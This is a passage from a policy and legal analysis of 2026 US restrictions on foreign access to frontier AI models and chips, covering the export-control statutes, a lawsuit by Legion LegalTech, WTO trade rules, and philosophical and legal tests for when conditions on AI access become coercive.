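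Diversion also becomes a less convincing justification over time. The exemptions of 26 June show that officials could draw finer distinctions within two weeks, but they kept the ban on Fable 5 for another four days, including for foreign staff at Anthropic, whose identities the company knew.

Commerce may have picked the wrong rule. Section 744.6 of the same regulations restricts the support Americans may give foreign military-intelligence users, and it covers services as well as exports. Using it could have avoided much of the argument about whether a reply to a prompt is an export. Officials would still have needed a connection to the listed countries, so they could have required Anthropic to keep out Chinese and Russian intelligence services but would have struggled to justify excluding a Canadian hospital.

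Sanctions law would not obviously have been a better basis for the restrictions. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, but sanctions under that Act require a declared national emergency. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the emergency declared over information technology in 2019 deals with technology coming into the United States. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter.

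### Free speech

Another limit in the emergency powers Act, the Berman Amendment, stops the president from restricting trade in information or "informational materials" such as publications and films. Legion LegalTech, the company that sued over the June order, argues that Fable 5 and its answers qualify. In 2020 federal judges relied on the same amendment when they blocked President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. The section on emerging technology that Lutnick cited also refers to these exclusions, so the argument may matter even though the government did not use sanctions law. But the amendment has exceptions for some security-related exports, and officials would say those exceptions were meant to include exploit code.

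The restrictions could also be challenged under the First Amendment. In the 1990s programmers challenged export controls on encryption software, and an appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code. Americans also have a right to receive information as well as to publish it. But foreigners abroad generally cannot claim First Amendment rights, and courts have not settled whether a model's answers are anybody's speech. A court could avoid the constitutional question by deciding the case on the 2018 Act.

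### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Legion is an American legal-technology company with offices and employees in Canada. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion filed its complaint on 23 June in the federal district court in Washington, asked a judge to vacate the order, and signalled that it would seek an injunction. According to War on the Rocks, Legion argues that no statute the government could plausibly cite gives it this power.

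A week later Commerce withdrew the licence requirement. No court appears to have ruled in the case by early December. Anthropic had the strongest claim to challenge the order but negotiated instead, and HSF Kramer advised other businesses that negotiating might get them faster and better results than a lawsuit. That is good advice for one company, but if every developer follows it, the courts may never decide whether the government has the power to impose such a requirement.

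Legion would have to get past several obstacles before a judge considered what counts as an export. Most people who sue a federal agency use the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts strike down decisions that are arbitrary or badly explained, but Congress exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from that kind of review. Legion can still argue that officials acted wholly outside their powers, a type of claim the Supreme Court compared to a "Hail Mary pass" in 2025, or that they breached the Constitution. Both claims are harder to win.

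Legion also did not receive the letter. The order cut off its Canadian staff from Fable 5, and its American staff lost access too because Anthropic could not separate the two groups. The government could argue that cutting off the Americans was Anthropic's choice, but officials knew this would happen if they gave the company so little time.

Legion's case may also be moot, because it asked for the order's removal rather than damages, and a court normally dismisses such a case when there is no longer an order to vacate. Legion could reply that the government stopped voluntarily and can start again at any time. The Supreme Court accepted a similar reply in 2024 from a man whom the government had removed from its no-fly list after he sued, because officials had not shown that they would not put him back on. Legion's version is reasonable, since the government has never disclaimed the power it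 used in June. But Legion might have to show that it is likely to be affected again, which is harder now that Anthropic has promised to coordinate with the government on future models.

Judges may also defer to officials on national security. Courts have split in a parallel dispute over the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. In August a California judge called the designation unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September a divided appeals court in Washington ruled that the Pentagon was justified in citing security concerns (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). Both cases concern military purchasing, not exports, so neither decides Legion's case. But an appeal by Legion would go to the Washington court, whose ruling was more favorable to the government.

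The government's authority over the weights looks sound, and its authority over particular dangerous outputs is arguable. Its claim to authority over all remote use by all foreigners, which it needed in June, is the weakest of the three.

### What trade law says about export restrictions

Foreign governments have no rights under the Export Control Reform Act, but WTO members have made commitments to each other, mainly in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which covers goods, and the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS).

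| Provision | What it provides |
|---|---|
| GATT Article XI:1 | Members may tax exports but may not ban them or restrict them through quotas, licences or other measures |
| GATT Article XI:2(a) | Members may restrict exports temporarily to prevent or relieve critical shortages of essential products |
| GATT Article XX(j) | Members may take measures essential to acquiring or distributing products in short supply, if they respect every member's right to an equitable share |
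| GATT Article XXI(b) | Members may take action they consider necessary for their essential security interests, in listed circumstances such as war or another "emergency in international relations" |
| GATS Articles XVI and XVII | Members must admit foreign suppliers, and treat them as well as their own, in the service sectors they have agreed to open |
| GATS Article XIV *bis* | The security exception again, for services |

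A measure can break Article XI without being a formal ban. In 1988 a panel under the old GATT system considered Japan's efforts to stop its companies selling semiconductors too cheaply abroad. Japanese officials had mostly used requests and monitoring, and companies had good reasons to comply. The panel treated this as a government restriction. It also treated delays of up to three months in issuing export licences as restrictions. Washington's requests to AI developers work in a similar way, and a licence queue for data centres in Malaysia might too.

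*China – Raw Materials* shows how narrow the shortage exception is. China limited exports of several minerals, including a kind of bauxite that steelmakers use to line furnaces, and the United States, the European Union and Mexico complained to the WTO. In 2011 the panel agreed that bauxite could be essential to China, but it found that the quota was not temporary, because China had kept it for about a decade and seemed ready to keep it until the reserves ran out. The Appellate Body, the WTO's court of appeal, upheld that result in 2012. It said that a government does not have to set an end date in advance, but the restriction must bridge a passing need and the shortage must be of decisive importance.

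*India – Solar Cells* concerned India's requirement that some solar-power developers use Indian-made cells. India argued that cells were in short supply because Indian factories made too few of them. The panel and the Appellate Body rejected this argument in 2016. A product is in short supply under Article XX(j) only if the quantity available from all sources, including imports, is too small to meet demand in the relevant market, so a country cannot use the exception just because it wants its own industry.

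*Russia – Traffic in Transit* was the first ruling on the security exception. Russia had stopped Ukrainian goods from crossing its territory on their way to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. It argued that the panel had no right to examine the matter, and the United States, which was not a party, supported that view of the exception. In 2019 the panel rejected this argument and decided for itself whether an emergency existed. It described an emergency as armed conflict, or a serious crisis or instability around a state, and found that political or economic rivalry was not enough.

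But once the panel had found an emergency, it gave Russia wide discretion. A government can define its own essential security interests if it does so in good faith, and its measures only have to be a plausible way to protect them. Russia won because it was in open conflict with Ukraine and the transit limits were plausibly related to that conflict.

### Applying the tests to a home-first rule for chips

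The January 2026 rule on H200-class chips, for example, combines a quota with discretionary licences and bars exports that would delay American orders. Because it restricts exports of goods, it appears to breach Article XI:1 of the GATT unless an exception applies. The United States might argue that it is not restricting its own exports because many of the chips come from Taiwan, but a panel could answer that Nvidia still sells them from California.

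The critical-shortage exception might cover part of the rule. Hospitals, banks and laboratories need compute, so a panel could well accept that advanced chips are essential. Rental prices and order backlogs are good evidence of a shortage. It is much less certain that the shortage is temporary, because one forecast had it lasting through 2029 and demand for compute has no natural limit. BIS also did not tie the rule to the shortage. The rule would remain in force after every American buyer had enough chips, and its cap depends on past sales rather than current waiting times.

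The United States would have a stronger case under Article XX(j) than India had with solar cells, because chips are scarce everywhere, not just in American factories. It would also have to show that the rule leaves other members an equitable share, a term no panel has defined exactly. The cap at half the American volume might pass on its own. The promise not to delay American orders would be harder to defend. If exporters kept it strictly during a shortage, Chinese buyers would get no chips until every American order had been filled on time, which is hard to describe as an equitable share.

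Article XX also forbids arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries in the same position. A shortage in Texas is no reason to limit US sales to China while leaving sales to Germany unrestricted. The United States would have to justify the difference on security grounds, which fall under Article XXI.

To use that part of Article XXI, the United States would have to show an emergency. American officials could point to the intense rivalry with China, cyber attacks and the threat to Taiwan. But two panels rejected similar American claims in December 2022, over steel and aluminium tariffs and over labels on goods from Hong Kong, because they did not find the tension grave enough. The United States could instead cite another part of Article XXI, which covers trade carried on to supply a military establishment and doesn't require an emergency. That part would fit a ban on sales to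 Chinese weapons laboratories much better than a cap on sales to shopping websites. The 25% fee also makes the security case look weaker, since a panel might ask why paying the government a share would make a dangerous sale acceptable.

A restriction is therefore easier to defend under the shortage exception if it is temporary and shares chips among all foreign buyers, but easier to defend under the security exception if it singles out one country and ignores the shortage. BIS mixed the two approaches, which makes its restrictions harder to defend. A bill like the GAIN AI Act would have the same problem because it would put American buyers ahead of those in selected countries only.

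In December 2022 China challenged American chip controls at the WTO by requesting formal consultations, the first step in a dispute. The United States replied that national security was not a suitable subject for the WTO, and China has apparently not asked for a panel.

### Applying the tests to a ban on hosted access

Hosted access to a model is probably a service under WTO law. In *US – Gambling* (2005), the Appellate Body treated online betting from Antigua as a service supplied across a border, and it is hard to distinguish that from a model on a server in Virginia answering foreign users' questions. The status of downloaded weights is less certain, because WTO members have argued since the 1990s about whether a file sent over the internet is a good or a service.

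If hosted access is a service, importers cannot rely on their best rule, GATT Article XI, because GATS has no equivalent. GATS commitments protect foreign suppliers who want to enter a market, but a British bank that loses Claude is a foreign customer of an American supplier. The United States did not promise Britain that Anthropic would keep serving such customers. An order that cuts off every foreigner from a model can therefore be much easier to defend at the WTO than a modest quota on chips.

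A foreign company that sells services in the United States has a better claim. For example, a Canadian firm might find software flaws for American clients and compete with American firms that can use Mythos 5. After 26 June 2026, only American organisations were on the approved list. The United States made broad commitments on computer services in 1994, and Canada could argue that it was treating a Canadian supplier worse than American rivals by denying the supplier a tool they had. The claim would have been weaker two weeks earlier, when everyone had lost access to the model.

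The United States would answer that there was no order from 30 June and that Anthropic was choosing its own partners. The Japanese semiconductor case suggests this might not be enough if officials were in practice deciding who got access. The United States could also invoke the security exception. A worldwide limit on a model with unusual hacking ability is at least plausibly connected to security, because spies can use anyone's account, but the United States would again have to show an emergency in international relations.

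The same gap in GATS helps China. If China stopped its companies from serving foreigners through an API, importing countries would have as little legal basis to object as they had in June. The October draft, however, does not restrict such services.

### What a ruling is worth while appeals are blocked

The United States has blocked appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body for years, and since December 2019 the body has not had enough members to hear new appeals. A panel's report becomes binding only after any appeal is over. A government that loses can therefore appeal, a tactic trade lawyers call "appealing into the void", and keep the report from becoming binding.

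In November 2022 a WTO panel found that Indonesia's ban on exporting nickel ore broke Article XI and that the shortage exception did not apply. Indonesia appealed the next month and kept the ban. The United States also appealed the steel and Hong Kong rulings and kept its measures, saying it would not let the WTO judge its essential security. It would very likely respond the same way to a ruling against its restrictions on chips or models.

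China, by contrast, belongs to an arrangement whose members, including the European Union, Japan, Canada, Brazil and Britain, have agreed to use arbitrators for appeals between themselves. If China restricted exports of goods to one of them, that member could get a final ruling. After China lost the raw materials case under the old system, it removed the quotas, but only at the end of 2012, three and a half years after the complaint.

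Delay would be a serious problem even if appeals worked. Ukraine waited more than two and a half years for a WTO ruling on transit, while Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 for eighteen days. WTO remedies usually cover only future conduct, so a government that has already lifted its restriction owes nothing for the harm it caused. A private company could not use a WTO ruling in an American court, because Congress has barred such claims.

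A favourable panel report can still help a government that wants to retaliate. A member ordinarily needs the WTO's permission to raise tariffs in response to a breach. In 2021 the European Union changed its law so that it can retaliate without that permission when the other side appeals to the WTO's defunct Appellate Body, and Brazil passed a similar law in 2022. A panel report would strengthen the political case for either to act. The EU also has an anti-coercion law that does not require a WTO ruling.

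## When a condition on access is reasonable and when it is coercive

A government can legally use access to AI to coerce another country. Trade law gives importing countries little protection when they lose access to a hosted model, so they will often have to argue that a cut-off was unfair rather than illegal. Philosophers, political scientists and lawyers have proposed tests to distinguish fair conditions from coercive ones, but these tests sometimes give different results.

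### Threats, offers and the baseline

In his 1969 essay *Coercion*, the philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished threats from offers by comparing the result of refusing with a baseline, which he took to be the normal and expected course of events. A robber who demands a wallet at gunpoint makes a threat, because refusing leaves the victim worse off than if the robber had never appeared. A baker who asks $5 for a loaf makes an offer, because a customer who refuses loses nothing.

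One of Nozick's examples fits AI supply closely. A dealer regularly sells drugs to an addict for $20. One day he refuses the money and demands that the addict beat somebody up instead. Nozick thought the dealer was threatening to withhold the drugs, since the addict could normally have bought them. A stranger who made the same proposal would be making an offer, because the addict had expected nothing from him. A country that already runs its services on Claude or Nvidia chips is like the addict facing his regular dealer, while a country seeking its first shipment is like the addict facing the stranger.

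"Expected" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats his slave every day and now promises to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer if the baseline is an ordinary day, but a threat if the baseline is how people should treat each other. Nozick suggested using whichever baseline the recipient prefers, which makes the owner's proposal a threat.

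Alan Wertheimer, in his 1987 book *Coercion*, relied more on what each side is entitled to. He drew two tests from how courts handle contracts and confessions made under pressure. To be coercive, a proposal must be wrongful and must leave the other side no reasonable choice but to accept. In a standard pair of examples, a pharmacist charges a patient $50 for urgently needed medicine. A private pharmacist is making an offer if the price is fair, but a public pharmacist who must supply the medicine for free is making a threat, because the patient is already entitled to it. Wertheimer accepted that more than one baseline can be useful and that the choice depends on what is at issue, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*.

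Harry Frankfurt objected to using the expected course of events as a test at all. *Coercion* (2026), a set of lecture notes, gives his example of a merchant who raises prices, which leaves customers worse off than before but is only a poorer offer. Frankfurt preferred to ask what would happen without the proposer's involvement. By that test, a producing country would almost never be making a threat if it withheld its own models, because the models would not exist without its developers.

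These accounts all focus on the person receiving the proposal. The philosopher Scott Anderson points out in *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* that most work since Nozick does the same, and he puts more weight on the coercer. For AI, his approach means looking at how a producing state gains power over its customers.

### How control of a hub becomes leverage

Money, goods and information travel through networks in which a few hubs have far more connections than the rest. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, argue that a state can use such a hub against others if it has legal authority over the hub and suitable institutions at home. The state can collect information from the traffic, which they call the panopticon effect, or cut others off from the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect.

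The 2019 paper "Weaponized Interdependence" compared how states can use two networks to collect information and exclude other states. In financial messaging, which banks use to arrange transfers, the United States and its allies could do both as long as they agreed with each other. On the internet, the United States could collect information by itself, but at the time it had no domestic institutions that would let it demand another state's exclusion. In 2026 the Commerce Department shut every foreigner out of two internet services with a single letter, although its legal authority to do so is doubtful.

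The panopticon effect gets less attention in arguments about AI, but it can harm an importing country even if supply never stops. Anthropic required Fable 5 customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could detect attacks on the model's safeguards. A government that obtained such records could learn a good deal about what foreign banks and ministries were working on.

Earlier writers on interdependence, such as Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, expected networks to develop several hubs and lopsided dependence to shrink over time. That is happening faster for models than for chips. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* argues that export controls still hinder their targets in chipmaking equipment but can no longer determine who leads in AI, because open-weight models spread so easily. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade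 Intelligence* adds that American leverage will last only while the capability gap is large and allies find the terms credible enough to stay.

Leverage alone is not coercion, because a state that controls a hub may never use its power, or may use it to require something sensible, such as guards at a data centre. Farrell and Newman explain when pressure is likely to work, but judging when it is wrong requires another test.

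### The European Union's definition

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/2675* (2023), usually called the Anti-Coercion Instrument, has the most usable legal definition. A foreign government engages in economic coercion when it applies or credibly threatens a measure affecting trade or investment in order to make the EU or a member state adopt, change or drop a particular act, and so interferes with its legitimate sovereign choices. Omissions also count, so refusing to issue export licences could qualify.

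EU officials must consider five factors:

- how severe, broad and lasting the measure is, and how much pressure it creates;
- whether the foreign government has a pattern of such interference;
- how far the measure intrudes on an area of EU or national sovereignty;
- whether the foreign government has a legitimate concern that other countries recognise;
- whether it first made serious attempts, in good faith, to settle the matter by negotiation or adjudication.

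Legitimate concerns include international peace and security, human rights and the environment. A limit on a model that can write exploit code could fall under international peace and security.

The regulation may also cover informal government requests. Under the international rules it adopts, a company that acts on a government's instructions is acting for that government. If the US government told a developer to keep a model from a French agency until France changed a law, the EU could treat the company's refusal as a US government measure. But the EU would need evidence of the instruction, and such requests are usually private.

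The procedure can take a little over six months, far longer than the June 2026 shutdown lasted. The Commission normally has up to four months to examine a measure, and the member states normally have up to ten weeks to decide whether it is coercive. The regulation is therefore better suited to a standing threat than to a sudden cut-off. It protects only the EU and its members, so Brazil and Malaysia, for example, cannot invoke it.

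### The Nicaragua judgment

In the early 1980s the United States stopped its economic aid to Nicaragua and cut its import quota for Nicaraguan sugar by 90%. On 1 May 1985 it banned trade altogether. Nicaragua argued before the International Court of Justice (1986) that these steps together were an unlawful intervention in its affairs.

The International Court of Justice defined intervention in terms that seemed to help Nicaragua. It held that a state may not coerce another state over choices that state is free to make, such as its economic system or foreign policy. By twelve votes to three, the court found that the United States had broken this rule by arming and training the contra rebels. But it was "unable to regard" the American economic measures against Nicaragua as a breach, and gave almost no reasons.

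EU lawmakers interpret the same law differently. In the preamble to their regulation, they wrote that economic coercion is unlawful above a threshold, relying on a 1970 United Nations declaration that the judges had also used. The two positions are compatible only if the measures against Nicaragua fell below that threshold. It is hard to believe that a complete trade ban by a much larger country did, so a producing state has a good argument that the EU overstates the law.

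Nicaragua did win on the embargo, for a different reason. The judges said that a state need not continue trading "longer than it sees fit" unless it has made a commitment. The United States had made one in a 1956 treaty of friendship and commerce, which either side could end with a year's written notice. It imposed the embargo on the same day it gave notice, which broke the treaty. An importing country could make a similar case if it had a written promise of AI supply, but not if it had only been a good customer.

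### Whether anyone is owed access

Defenders of broad state discretion say nobody is owed another country's models. Portugal has no treaty that promises it Claude, so any terms the United States sets are offers that Portugal can decline. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* makes a related point when it criticizes European leaders for not trying to negotiate guaranteed early access to the most capable systems. The EU got access to the earlier Mythos model about two months after Anthropic first shared it with a small group.

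This view is persuasive about access a country has never had. A bank in Milan that never used Mythos 5 has not had it taken away. The view is much less persuasive as a defence of every possible condition. Demanding money for silence about an embarrassing truth is blackmail, even if the person demanding it is free to publish the truth or keep quiet. Similarly, a state's right to withhold a model does not give it the right to ask for anything in exchange.

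The opposing view is that encouraging other countries to rely on a product creates a duty to them. Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* notes that the administration had set up a programme to promote exports of the full American AI stack and then told Anthropic to deny foreigners access to the models.

The strength of such a claim depends on whether officials gave an assurance, whether someone made a costly decision because of it, and whether that decision was reasonable. Fable 5's customers have a weak claim on all three counts, because the model had been on sale for three days and no official had promised that it would stay available.

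Data-centre operators in Malaysia have a much stronger claim. They spent heavily on sites that could serve Chinese tenants while BIS's written advice allowed rentals to them, and the November 2026 rule then gave the larger ones 90 days to get a licence. Morrison Foerster says BIS also made "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier deployments of this kind. Some operators may therefore have to defend business they had good reason to think was lawful.

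General encouragement probably does not count as a commitment. In the Nicaragua case, the US Congress had accused Nicaragua's government of breaking its promise to hold free elections, but the judges found that the government had made only a political pledge. A speech about sharing American AI with the world probably would not count as a commitment either. The judges also noted that Nicaragua must have known its aid was conditional, because the law that granted it set conditions.

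Importers have had a similar warning since the June order ended. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Lutnick wrote that the Commerce Department could restore the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Writing for the Hudson Institute, Tsiphorah Fried concludes that governments can no longer assume that frontier models are simply services available worldwide.

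If a warning settled whether a condition was coercive, however, a producing state could escape its obligations by being unreliable. Each cut-off would lower what importers expect, so the next threat would look more like an offer. The slave owner's promise also looks like an offer when people compare it with an ordinary day for the slave.

The most defensible version of the reliance argument is that customers who built on a product with official encouragement can fairly ask for notice and time to move, unless the danger is immediate, but not for permanent supply. The 1956 treaty worked roughly this way, since either side could leave but had to give a year's notice.

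### Access tied to unrelated demands

On 25 August 2025, President Trump threatened new tariffs and "Export restrictions on our Highly Protected Technology and Chips" unless foreign governments removed their digital services taxes, which fall mainly on large American technology companies (The Star's *Trump vows export curbs, tariffs in digital tax reprisal* (2025)). Paula Pinho, a European Commission spokeswoman, answered that regulating economic activity on its own territory was the EU's "sovereign right" (Bloomberg's *EU Defends Digital Taxes After Trump Calls Them Unfair on US* (2025)).

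Trump named no country, and no chip restriction appears to have followed. Euronews' *Trump threatens tariffs on nations imposing digital taxes on US tech* (2025) reports that Canada had dropped its digital tax two months before the threat to improve its chances of a trade deal, while Britain got a deal and kept its 2% tax. Canada's decision shows that American trade pressure can change a tax, but it came too early to be a result of the threat over chips.

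Trump had a better opportunity to trade access for a concession in June 2026. On June 26, while foreigners were still locked out of Fable 5, he threatened a 100% tariff on goods from any country that taxed American digital services. He could instead have offered to restore access in return for dropping the taxes, but *Trump threatens 100% tax on European imports if countries impose tax* (Binkley, 2026) reports no mention of AI models or chips.

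European officials were wary anyway. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that the Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 1 July, as the EU prepared for talks with Washington on frontier models, chips and cybersecurity, that "our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation". Officials from friendly countries outside Europe had concerns too. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that partners should help design the controls rather than have "something that gets imposed".

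The tax dispute has resumed. António Costa, the president of the European Council, included a 3% digital services tax in his budget plan for 2028 to 2034 (Stanciuc 2026, *Tech lobby CCIA urges EU leaders to reject a 3% digital services*). By 27 November, EU leaders were open to a fight with Trump over the tax, according to Raw Story's *'Tide is turning'* (2026), citing Politico.

American officials have gone beyond threats with China. In May 2025 the Commerce Department told the main suppliers of chip-design software that they needed licences to sell to Chinese customers. It withdrew the requirement in early July, after Beijing agreed to ease its limits on rare-earth exports. Later that month the administration said it would let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip to China, and Lutnick said officials had included this in the deal over rare-earth magnets.

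Officials had justified the H20 restriction on security grounds, and receiving magnets does not make the chip less useful to the Chinese military. The bargain therefore suggests that they thought the risk was tolerable or considered getting the magnets more important. The two governments were also each withholding something the other needed, which makes it harder to call either of them the victim.

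Britain faced milder pressure. Press reports in December 2025 said that the United States had paused a technology agreement covering AI, partly because of Britain's digital tax and food standards. The pause put cooperation at risk, but British customers kept their access to chips and models.

Some demands are only partly related to the stated risk. In March 2026, US officials were considering a rule that would require foreign countries to invest in American AI data centres or give security guarantees before importing 200,000 or more chips, according to Alper and Nellis of Reuters. At about two kilowatts each, 200,000 chips would need 400 megawatts, so this condition would apply only to very large projects. But the same draft would have required American permission for nearly all exports of AI chips (Bloomberg, *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales*, 2026).

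A security guarantee addresses the risk that chips will end up with an adversary, whereas investment in the same industry does not, even if a buyer is glad to make it. Morrison Foerster lists no investment requirement among the changes that BIS made in November.

### Five cases compared

The theories depend on a few practical questions. Under the EU's definition, the main questions are whether a government is demanding a change in an unrelated policy and whether its measure addresses a real risk. The judges in the Nicaragua case considered proportion, and said that a measure under the treaty's security exception had to be necessary, not merely useful. Customers who relied on a supply will care about notice and a workable way to comply. Wertheimer's second test is the ability to leave, which also determines how much leverage a hub gives.

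Unequal treatment can be reasonable, as when a producing country treats a hostile intelligence service differently from an ally. RUSI suggests asking who sets the access tiers, on what published criteria, and what recourse is open to those placed in a less favourable tier.

The last case in the table is invented. A producing country gives an importing country 60 days to repeal a 3% digital tax and says it will otherwise cut off frontier models and new chips.

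| Question | June 2026 order | H200 supply certificate | November 2026 rule for five countries | China's draft weight licence | Invented tax demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it address the stated risk? | Partly; it also barred harmless users | Partly; the cap counts past sales, not current shortages | Yes for Malaysia; weak evidence for Brazil | Partly; public releases face lighter checks than private copies | No |
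| Is it proportionate? | No; it covered every foreigner | Roughly, apart from the 25% fee | Mostly; it requires a licence and is not a ban | Yes; hosted services are exempt | No |
| How much notice? | As little as 90 minutes | Little, but it eased earlier limits | Three days; 90 for existing sites | A month for comments; registration at once | 60 days |
| Does it treat foreign buyers equally? | Yes, allies and rivals alike | No; only China and Macau | No; American-owned buyers are exempt | Mostly; members of a China-backed AI body get easier terms | No; only the country with the tax |
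| Is there a way to comply? | Not for customers | Yes, if the seller has chips to spare | Yes; apply, and limit Chinese tenants | Yes; register and apply | Yes; repeal the tax |
| Can the buyer leave? | Easily from Fable 5, not from Mythos 5 | Only to scarcer Chinese chips | Hardly | Fairly easily | For routine models, but hardly for chips |
| Does it demand an unrelated policy? | No | No | No, but it presses governments to police evasion | No | Yes |

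Adding up the answers would be a mistake, because the invented demand does well on notice and offers a very clear way to comply, yet it is the most coercive of the five. The June order does badly on both, but the United States was not using it to change any foreign government's policy.

A restriction on something nobody else can supply protects more, but it also puts more pressure on the buyer. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* notes that Chinese models reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does. Foreign customers could therefore switch to them easily, which made the order less coercive, but attackers could too, which made it less useful.

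### Where the theories give different verdicts

The June order was harsh on foreign customers but probably did not coerce them. Coercion involves making somebody do something, and the order required nothing of a hospital in Lisbon or of the Portuguese government. The EU's definition supports the same conclusion, because Washington was not seeking any particular act from Europe. The order put pressure on Anthropic, which got its models back after making commitments to the US government.

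The order can still be unreasonable. CEPA's *US AI Export Controls Cause Furor* calls it unworkable and says that Anthropic could have complied only by firing its foreign employees. Anthropic in fact complied by switching the models off, but the order did leave foreign customers no way to qualify for access. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that shutting out allies and their AI safety institutes left the United States no better prepared for a crisis, and weakened the evidence and trust that governments would need in one. These are good objections to the order's breadth, whether or not anyone meant it to be coercive.

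Whether the H200 certificate is coercive depends on the baseline. Chinese buyers had faced stricter limits before January 2026, so case-by-case licences were an offer compared with what they could expect. But trade rules generally forbid export quotas, and by that standard the buyers were getting less than China was entitled to. The answer under Wertheimer's approach would therefore depend on whether the American security defence is sound. Frankfurt's approach would favour the United States either way, because the H200 would not exist without American chip designers.

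Of the four real measures, the November rule comes closest to putting pressure on a government. Because BIS threatened to penalise countries that tolerate evasion, Malaysian officials deciding how strictly to police their own data centres have to consider how the United States will react. Prime Minister Anwar's remark that Malaysia had "no other choice" on the American conditions seems to meet Wertheimer's second test, but the first test, whether the demand is wrongful, matters too. Asking a country to stop smuggling through its ports is not wrongful, though asking it to turn away lawful Chinese investors would come much closer to dictating its foreign policy.

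China's draft is the mildest of the five as written, because it takes away nothing that foreign users already have and nobody had promised them the next release. Whether it is coercive depends on how officials use their discretion. If they approved licences automatically for most countries but withheld them from one that had criticised Beijing, Nozick and the EU's lawyers would both have reason to call that coercion.

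For the invented tax demand, the importing country's choice can be put in numbers. Suppose that the tax raises €5 billion a year and that losing access would cost €20 billion. Repeal is the cheaper course if:

probability of a cut-off × €20 billion > €5 billion

On cost alone, the country should give in if it thinks the threat is more than 25% likely to be carried out. If it has a good open model ready and enough chips of its own, the loss might fall to €8 billion, and giving in would make sense only if that probability exceeded 62.5%. Preparation makes the country much harder to pressure, but it doesn't make the demand fairer.

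Nozick counted an attempt as coercion only if it succeeded. By that standard, a country that kept its tax and accepted the loss of access was threatened but not coerced. EU law allows action against a credible threat before anyone gives in, which makes more sense for a law meant to deter. On a broad reading of the Nicaragua judgment, the importing country would have no complaint under customary international law, whether or not it gave in.

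A producing country's best defence is that governments often link unrelated subjects. Trade negotiators exchange concessions on fish for concessions on cars, and in 2020 the EU itself withdrew some of Cambodia's tariff preferences over human rights abuses. The EU can reply that human rights are on its list of internationally recognised concerns. The United States could answer that discrimination against its companies is a recognised concern too, and Trump says digital taxes discriminate against them while giving Chinese companies a "complete pass".

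That answer might succeed if it were true. Under the regulation's preamble, coercion is unlawful when it seeks something that a country "is not obliged to perform", so a demand to repeal a tax that already breaks a trade commitment would be easier to defend. But the producing country would have to show the breach, and EU officials would ask whether it had first tried to settle the dispute in good faith. Even with a strong case, it would struggle to justify switching off software that hospitals use in response to a tax on advertising revenue.
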